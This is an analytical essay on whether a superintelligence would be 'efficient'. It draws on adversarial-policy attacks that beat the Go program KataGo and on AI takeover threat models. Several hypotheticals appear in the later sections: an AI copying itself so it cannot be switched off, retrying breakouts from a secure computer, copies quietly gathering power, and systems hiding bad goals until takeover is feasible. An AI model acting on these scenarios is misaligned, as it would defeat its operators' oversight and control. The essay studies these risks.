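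The inference that a superintelligence would make no errors humans can see works only if you know its goals and the options open to it. A system that seems to be blundering may have a different goal. It must also be able to think of every useful plan that people can think of, which is a demanding requirement.

An ordinary person is already in this position with a chess program. If it makes a move she didn't expect, she should conclude that her own idea was worse, since she can't find a real mistake by looking at the board. Arbital doesn't extend this to the strongest human players, because even modern programs sometimes make real mistakes that those players can recognize.

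A system that exactly matched the best human answer to every question would be efficient, since nobody could improve on its answers, but it wouldn't be strongly superhuman at anything. Conversely, a system might be far better than everyone on average and still occasionally make a mistake that a child could point out. Yudkowsky therefore needs a reason to think that a superintelligence would also be efficient.

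### The self-correction argument

A reader's comment on the Arbital entry offers a short proof that humans could not predict errors in a superintelligence's answers. It assumes that an AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew about. It also assumes that predicting the errors in one's own predictions is itself a task, so a superintelligence is by definition better at it than humans. If a human could predict an error in a superintelligence's answer, the superintelligence could predict it too and would already have corrected it.

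A perfect reasoner needs only one correction. If its first estimate is 100 and it expects the true value to average 110, it changes its estimate to 110 and can predict no further error.

The proof's weak point is its assumption that a machine that is better at a task is better every time. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 errors in its first drafts and catches 990 of them. The best human reviewer would catch only 100, but those include five of the ten that the machine missed. The machine finds nearly ten times as many errors as the reviewer, yet the reviewer can still see five that remain. The proof works only if the machine must be at least as good as people at spotting each small class of error. Yudkowsky's definition requires this if a domain can be as small as a single chess position. If domains are broad, a machine can meet the definition and still leave errors that people can see.

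The premise about correcting known biases also assumes that a system that knows about an error can fix it. A biased numerical estimate is easy to correct, but a tennis player may know that her serve tends to land long and still serve long. A machine might also leave a known error alone because fixing it would take more effort than it is worth, as with the one postcode in a thousand that it still misreads. And a system's reports may differ from its best estimates, so a predictable error in them may reflect its goals rather than a flaw in its reasoning.

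These objections show only that the proof doesn't rule out visible errors, not that a superintelligence would make them. Yudkowsky, replying to another comment on the entry, called efficiency extremely plausible given enough raw cognitive power. He added that a machine that wasn't efficient at chess must not be able to play superhuman chess, but the record of Go programs suggests that this is wrong.

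### How a weak player beat KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program that David Wu published in 2019. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then checks the suggestions by looking ahead. Programmers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. KataGo learned by playing millions of games against itself.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, called *adversaries*, purely to beat the Go program KataGo. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query the network for KataGo's move in any position but couldn't inspect the network itself. The adversaries began with random play, so they practised against early, weak versions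 of KataGo before playing the strongest.

One adversary learned to make KataGo pass too soon. It left a few doomed stones in areas that KataGo controlled, and when KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game. The rules in use didn't remove doomed stones at the end, so KataGo got no points for those areas. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. Human players would have agreed that the stones were dead, so this was arguably a quirk of computer scoring. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until it was safe, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version.

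They then trained a new adversary against the repaired version, using about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's training. The result was much more serious, because this adversary also beat the original KataGo when KataGo searched deeply.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
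| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Only 50 games were played at that setting, so the attack's true win rate there could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent. More thinking clearly helped KataGo, but it still lost most of the games.

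The opponent lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. A player captures stones in Go by filling every empty point next to them, and KataGo badly misjudges whether a ring is in danger. It typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often that estimate fell only one move before it lost the ring.

The adversary is terrible at Go, and amateurs beat it because they don't fall for the ring. But it scores 97.3 per cent against KataGo, which implies a lead of about 620 points by the chess rating formula. A rating based on those games would put it far above the strongest program available.

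People can use the trick too. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat anyone. Other players have since used rings to beat several other leading Go programs.

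Without the trick, the gap runs the other way. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, but only with a two-stone head start. Shin said he still couldn't be confident of beating it consistently on those terms. So the best player in the world needs two stones, while a much weaker player who knows about rings could give away nine. (The opponents were different versions of KataGo, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.)

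Shin also noticed a milder weakness. KataGo "doesn't take desperate risks" even when it is behind. A program trained by playing itself evaluates moves as if its opponent will answer well, so it tends not to set traps. A human player in a losing position would see that a trap was the better plan.

These results make it unclear whether KataGo counts as superhuman at Go. It beats almost everyone by a huge margin, but Yudkowsky's definition requires a superintelligence to be better than all humans, and a person who knows the trick usually wins. In a contest, the definition therefore rules out any weakness that lets people win regularly. It is less strict about forecasting or medicine, because a system can have the best record by a wide margin and still make a few errors that somebody could have pointed out.

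### The defences

Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. At first they made up 0.08 per cent of its practice games, which was enough to stop the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of its games against the improved network at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested more thorough defences. KataGo's developers had kept adding positions to its training. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which an adversary and a copy of KataGo took turns improving against each other, and built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network.

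| Defence | Attack that beat it | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More ring positions, to December 2023 | A "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| More ring positions, to May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defender quickly learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, but then lost to a new one. The defences did make attacking harder, and some attacks weakened when the defender searched more. One won 81 per cent of games when the defender used 512 visits per move, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. People also found the later attacks harder to copy. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes a game in which team member Kellin Pelrine beat the December 2023 network by hand, though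 only when the network was limited to one visit per move.

Wu, KataGo's developer, doesn't think anyone fully understands the weakness. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, Wu explains that rings are rare when a program plays itself and that there are a vast number of kinds, which differ in size, the space inside, the number of escape routes and other ways. Lessons from ordinary fights don't seem to carry over. Each adversary exploits one of the many flaws.

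The gift attack has a different cause. It depends on the rule against recreating an earlier position of the whole board, which makes a natural recapture illegal. That rule almost never matters, and changing it doesn't change the network's judgements in these positions.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says KataGo now judges the vast majority of its old problem positions correctly, but he considers the problem unsolved. A person can usually grasp the idea from a few examples, whereas the network needs to see nearly every variation. According to KataGo's training site, the project moved to stronger transformer networks in August and September 2026. The attacks described here all targeted earlier networks, so their win rates may not apply to the new ones. The vision transformer's defeat in 2024 suggests that changing the type of network isn't enough by itself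 to fix the problem.

It's debatable whether these were errors that humans could *see*. As far as Wang and colleagues know, enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years without exploiting the ring. It took a computer search to reveal it. Until then, KataGo may have looked efficient to every human player. A long record without visible errors is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

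### Uneven results in current language models

KataGo is narrow, so it may be unfair to judge general systems by it. The best language models of late 2026 are general, and their abilities are very uneven.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the model's score on the Remote Labor Index as 41.3 per cent. The index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the best score as 2.5 per cent when the index was new, and 16.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5.2's rivals in Anthropic's comparison score about 21 per cent, so 41.3 is a large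 jump, but judges could still see that the professional's work was better on nearly 59 per cent of the projects.

Models score much higher in mathematics. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reported that they had reached 94 per cent by September on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. That score predates Fable 5.2, so the two figures come from different models. They also aren't directly comparable, because the freelance index uses professionals' work as its standard, so 41.3 per cent is far below professional level, whereas very few mathematicians could solve more than a small part of FrontierMath.

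Neither test cleanly measures visible errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that in June its staff corrected 135 problems across the whole benchmark and removed 12, so some apparent machine errors may have been human errors. The freelance index compares one model with 358 freelancers, each working in their own field, and no single person could do all 240 of its projects well. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a freelancer's whole job.

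Guessing is closer to the errors that epistemic efficiency rules out. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model that can't answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Its figures come from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). The last column applies them to a hypothetical model that knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100.

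| Model | Guesses when it doesn't know | Wrong answers among those it gives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 3% |

If the first of these models states all its answers with equal confidence, anyone who has seen its record can predict that it is overconfident, even without knowing any of the correct answers. A better reasoner doesn't necessarily guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra was second in the firm's overall ranking in November, but it guesses nearly fifteen times as often as Gemini 4 Argon.

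This doesn't prove that the model can't recognise its own ignorance. Training that rewards right answers and doesn't penalise wrong ones encourages guessing, so the model may be guessing because it was trained to. In that case the self-correction argument's other premise fails, because the model could have the information it needs and still not use it to correct what it says.

### Systems that would meet the full definition

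No system discussed here meets Yudkowsky's definition, so none is a counterexample to his claim. KataGo can only play Go. A superintelligence would also have to be at least as good as people at learning a concept from a few examples, and better than Wang and colleagues at finding weaknesses in Go programs. It could train an adversary against itself, as they trained one against KataGo, so it would be strange if it kept losing to rings.

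It is easier for a system to find one of its own weaknesses than to find them all, though. KataGo still had weaknesses after nine rounds of attack and defence, and Wang and colleagues point out that any program must have some, since perfect play in a game as complex as Go is out of reach. Yudkowsky needs only the weaker claim that people couldn't find the ones that remain. Whether they could depends on the resources they are allowed. Finding the ring took more computing than a single graphics processor can do in 2,000 days, and the search was run against a frozen copy of KataGo that couldn't learn from its defeats. If "every human group" includes a team with a large computer and an unchanging copy of the superintelligence to practise on, efficiency is very hard to achieve. A system that kept learning would be much harder to exploit, because even KataGo could learn to resist any one attack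 with little computing.

A superintelligence that was only nearly efficient would still deserve most of the trust Yudkowsky wants to place in its judgement. Suppose it makes a mistake that people can spot in one decision out of a million, and people wrongly report a mistake in one out of a thousand. In a million decisions they will report about 1,001 mistakes, only one of them real, so they should nearly always assume that the machine is right. This reasoning works for the number of atoms in the Sun, since nobody chose that question to catch the machine out, but it fails against an opponent who knows about the one case in a million and can bring it about in every game.

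## Whether danger begins only at full superintelligence

Warnings that AI could escape human control often describe a superintelligence, but in the entry where he defines the term, Yudkowsky expects many or most problems of *alignment* to appear before full superintelligence. Alignment is the task of making an AI pursue what its designers want. He writes that supposing a system is superintelligent is usually sufficient for a problem to appear but "will rarely be necessary", and he asks people to name the particular ability that causes each problem.

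One worry is that an AI will copy itself to another computer so that its operators can't switch it off. A superintelligence with a reason to keep running would think of this, since people can. So would a system that knew a lot about computer security but was bad at poetry and medicine. Assuming superintelligence avoids arguments about whether an AI is clever enough to notice a particular opportunity, but a system can fall short of the definition and still be dangerous.

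Yudkowsky's example is a "limited genie", an AI so good at engineering that it can invent its own nanotechnology. Its designers have forbidden it to model human minds in detail, so that it won't learn to manipulate people. The genie isn't a superintelligence, because almost anybody would be better at predicting what people will do, but it could still cause a catastrophe with one badly chosen design.

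### Which problem appears at which level

The longer list of performance levels compares an AI with the people who build or run it, and also describes what those people should expect at each level.

| Level | What the operators should expect |
|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | No tactic that surprises them |
| Infrahuman | Some surprising tactics, but no surprising overall results |
| Par-human | They may lose any contest with the AI, and it may get past safeguards that take roughly human ability to defeat |
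| High-human | The AI will probably notice any strategy that they can see |
| Superhuman | The AI may use strategies they can't foresee, and may do things that people have found impossible |
| Efficient | The AI will notice every opportunity that they can see |
| Strongly superhuman | The AI may act faster than they can react, and may win from a much worse starting position |
| Optimal | No new problem at this level |

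The first serious problems come at the par-human level, well before the AI is better than anyone. An AI that wins one contest in ten can be dangerous if it can keep trying. The chance that twenty independent attempts to break out of a secure computer all fail is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. But if the operators notice the first failure and shut the system down, it has only a 10 per cent chance of getting out. The danger from a weak system therefore depends heavily on whether anyone is watching, and what they do when they catch it. (Yudkowsky would add that operators who have to win contests against their own AI have already made a mistake in designing it.)

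A system can be superhuman at finding security holes and infrahuman at conversation. It can also skip a level within one domain. KataGo, for example, is strongly superhuman in ordinary games of Go but not efficient. Optimal performance brings no new problem, but it matters for safety because operators can rule out strongly superhuman performance on a task only if they know how well the task can be done. They know this for logical tic-tac-toe but for hardly any task they would want to give an AI.

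### The argument about corporations

People have tried to settle how dangerous a superintelligence would be by comparing it to corporations, which are supposedly superintelligent already. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, sets out the comparison in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*. Corporations outperform individuals at a range of mental tasks and pursue profit, which is not the same as what humanity wants, so they can look like misaligned superintelligences. People who accept this tend to split along political lines. Some conclude that we should control corporations much more tightly or even destroy them, while others argue that superintelligences would be no more dangerous than companies.

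Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* compares the two one ability at a time. Companies are far better than individuals at work that many people can share. No single Boeing engineer, for example, could design an airliner as good as Boeing's. Companies do much worse at work that can't be divided. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft probably couldn't have played Go much better than its best player could alone, and Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a crowd of internet users. Hiring more people also doesn't make anyone think faster, so a company thinks no faster than its staff.

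Companies also aren't efficient, because outsiders can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following. Arbital points out that a company's share price often jumps when the company drops a policy that investors had known for years was a mistake. The investors had no way to profit from correcting the mistake, so it persisted. If companies were efficient, anyone could get the best nuclear plant imaginable by hiring a company under a well-written contract.

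A critic replied in the comments that this misses the point. The surviving copy of the page doesn't name the critic, but it was probably Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who argued with Yudkowsky in signed comments on another page of the site (Christiano 2015). According to the critic, hardly any arguments about superintelligence depend on efficiency, which roughly means being "smarter in every way" than people. Most of them are about systems that are smarter in some ways. The critic held that neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes qualitatively when the last human advantage disappears, and that the only change at that point is in how hard it is for people to do anything useful.

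The critic also thinks that assuming an AI is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier, because a system that understands people at least as well as we do can work out what we would object to, and a designer can build on that understanding. The limited genie can't do this. It may misread an instruction in a way no child would, and it's powerful enough for the mistake to matter. The critic is therefore willing to assume only that an AI is efficient relative to "an average college graduate", at least as a first step. In another discussion, a commenter accused Yudkowsky of switching between the view that researchers should concentrate on extremely powerful agents and the view that the main difficulties come at intermediate levels.

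Yudkowsky answered that the concept of efficiency is useful even if safety problems start earlier. People often predict that a very capable AI will do something to serve a particular goal. If somebody can think of a better way to serve that goal, the short reply is that an efficient AI would not choose the worse one. The concept also separates important superintelligences from much weaker things, such as corporations, that people are tempted to treat as equally worrying. He conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs.

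The concession accepts most of the critic's argument about thresholds, but the comparison with corporations still has problems unrelated to efficiency. Companies consist of people who would refuse to help wipe out humanity, and they face governments, customers and rival companies that think as fast as they do. Their executives also have private interests, so those who risked prison by having a rival's chief executive murdered would get only part of the benefit. An AI could run many copies of itself with the same goals, and could perhaps improve its own design. It might have these advantages long before it was better than people at everything.

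The comparison with corporations is still useful for showing how a future AI could understand human values without caring about them. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang had used it to argue that fears of AI were absurd. In reply, Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) points out that Facebook's staff know people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this. The post also suggests that an idealised corporation is a better mental picture of an AI than an idealised human, though neither is very good.

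### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, that people can foresee that a superintelligence would win without foreseeing what it would do. They use the chess program Stockfish as an example. Predicting all of its moves would require playing at least as well as it does, but almost anyone can predict that it will beat them.

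These two facts sit together oddly, because the moves determine the result. Suppose a position offers five plausible moves, of which one wins and four lose, and you have no idea which is which. You would give each move a 20 per cent chance of being the winner. If you also think that the program finds the winning move 99 per cent of the time, then you expect it to play each move with probability 1/5, and you expect it to win with probability 0.99. When it plays the third move, your probability that the third move wins rises to

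(0.2 × 0.99) / 0.2 = 0.99.

You learned something about chess from the move. You already knew all the rules, but neither you nor Stockfish can work out everything that follows from them, and Stockfish has worked out more than you have.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that, in the real world, an AI's exact actions become harder to predict as it gets smarter, but it becomes easier to predict that it will reach whatever outcome it is steering towards.

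The comparison with chess is sound, but only under certain conditions. We know Stockfish's goal is checkmate, but we may not know an AI's goals. Chess players start with the same pieces, whereas an AI would start with no army or factories, and its operators could turn it off. A large enough lead in skill can make up for a worse start, as when a strong chess player wins without a knight, but nobody knows how many missing pieces an AI's real-world disadvantages would equal. A stronger player can also lose to an opponent who has found the right trick, as KataGo did in Go.

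Stockfish, though, is not a superintelligence. It wins because it is far better than people at chess, and its lack of other abilities doesn't affect the game. The comparison therefore supports a claim about AIs that are far ahead of people in whatever abilities would decide a conflict between them, such as hacking, persuasion and planning. An AI could be far ahead in these abilities without meeting Yudkowsky's definition.

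A small lead would count for much less, particularly if luck plays a part. Christiano proposed a simple model in which two AI projects compete and the more productive one takes over the world. Each project's productivity varies by chance, typically by a factor of two in either direction. A project with a 5 per cent disadvantage still wins about 48 per cent of the time. A project would need to be about five times as productive as its rival to win 95 per cent of the time. Real struggles aren't this simple, but the model shows why the difference between "better than humans" and "far better than humans" matters for predicting the winner.

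### Overwhelming superintelligence

Some people who fear an AI takeover have stopped calling the AI they fear "superintelligence", because others apply the word to systems that are brilliant at a few coding tasks. One proposed replacement is *overwhelming superintelligence*, an AI that can outthink humanity as a whole. People who favor the term think that unless the designers of such a system hit a very narrow target, everyone will probably die, because it would push any small difference between its goals and ours to an extreme. They don't think this of every system smarter than the cleverest person, and they allow that a moderately superintelligent AI might be possible to build and control.

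The proposal drew several objections from other people in the field. One was that "overwhelming" describes a relationship rather than a level of intelligence. Whether an AI can defeat people depends on their defences as well as its abilities, and people never use all their abilities at once. If only a thousandth of humanity could coordinate against an AI, it would face eight million people. Eight million copies of a system no cleverer than those people would match them in number and would probably be much better organised.

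This makes it unclear what to measure. A company might run a huge number of moderately superintelligent copies, none of which is threatening alone. Without doing anything openly hostile, they could remain useful while steering a little more power towards themselves each year. Adding up all the copies' abilities gives the most cautious estimate of the danger, but it's the right estimate only to the extent that they can work together.

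Some people have conquered large parts of the world though they were only a little cleverer than those around them, and only in limited ways. Our ancestors won out over Neanderthals, yet there is no good evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent as individuals. Our ancestors may have been better at picking up and sharing inventions. These cases are weak evidence about machines, but they count against the idea that a takeover requires superintelligence. One suggested alternative threshold for danger is therefore "takeover-capable AI".

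Another suggested test is whether an AI could survive without human help. With internet access, it might earn money from mental work and order computer parts by post. With only the technology of the 1800s, it would have to mine coal and build a steam engine to power a mechanical computer, which would take much more ability. Whether a program passes the test therefore depends partly on its environment.

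An AI that nobody could control and a weaker one that could build it also call for different precautions. The only useful precaution against the first is not to build it. Operators may be able to control the second, and a large part of their job would be to stop it from building a stronger successor without permission. With enough computers, a moderately superintelligent AI might build one within months or years, but nobody knows how few computers would be enough. Yudkowsky seems to think it would need rather few, which would explain why the distinction interests him less than it does his critics.

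### Evidence for a lower threshold

Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which he and Yudkowsky debated at length, says the main disagreement is about what happens before superintelligence arrives. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay about the risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same point. The commenter, who puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 35 per cent, argues that if AIs roughly as good as people at software engineering, computer security and all remote jobs exist for several years before any wildly superhuman AI, that AI will arrive in a very different world. People could use the earlier systems to find security holes and monitor the later ones, provided the earlier systems were trustworthy.

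*Foom & Doom 1* argues that there may be no period when AI is dangerous but not yet superintelligent. It predicts that a new kind of AI, unlike language models, will go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence after perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. At the upper end, sixty researchers could do that in six months. *AI 2027*, another forecast, assumes millions of person-years for the same gap. If the lower estimate is right, lower thresholds for danger would exist in theory, but people would have little chance to study or use a system between them and superintelligence.

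The language models of late 2026 already lie between those points: they are very strong at mathematics and much weaker at freelance work. That favours the commenter's view for language models, but a different design could still skip the intermediate stage.

Someone who thinks full superintelligence is the important threshold should also change their mind if safety methods developed on weaker systems keep working as the systems improve, because researchers could then solve most of the problem on the weaker systems. If the methods fail abruptly at some level of ability, Yudkowsky's emphasis on very powerful systems would look right, even if weaker ones had also caused harm.

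Part of the argument that a superintelligence could take over assumes that it could almost eliminate the cost of moving fuel, weapons and spare parts. If war and industry stay as laborious for a machine as they are for us, even a very clever AI would need human cooperation for a long time, and people could limit what it does or bargain with it. Exercises that give AI systems realistic budgets and supply problems could test this before anyone builds a superintelligence. If a system with clear weaknesses beat a competent team in such an exercise, that would be strong evidence that danger begins before full superintelligence.

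Good behaviour by a weak system is less informative. Seeking power makes sense only if the attempt has a reasonable chance of success, so a weak system with bad goals might behave much like one with good goals.
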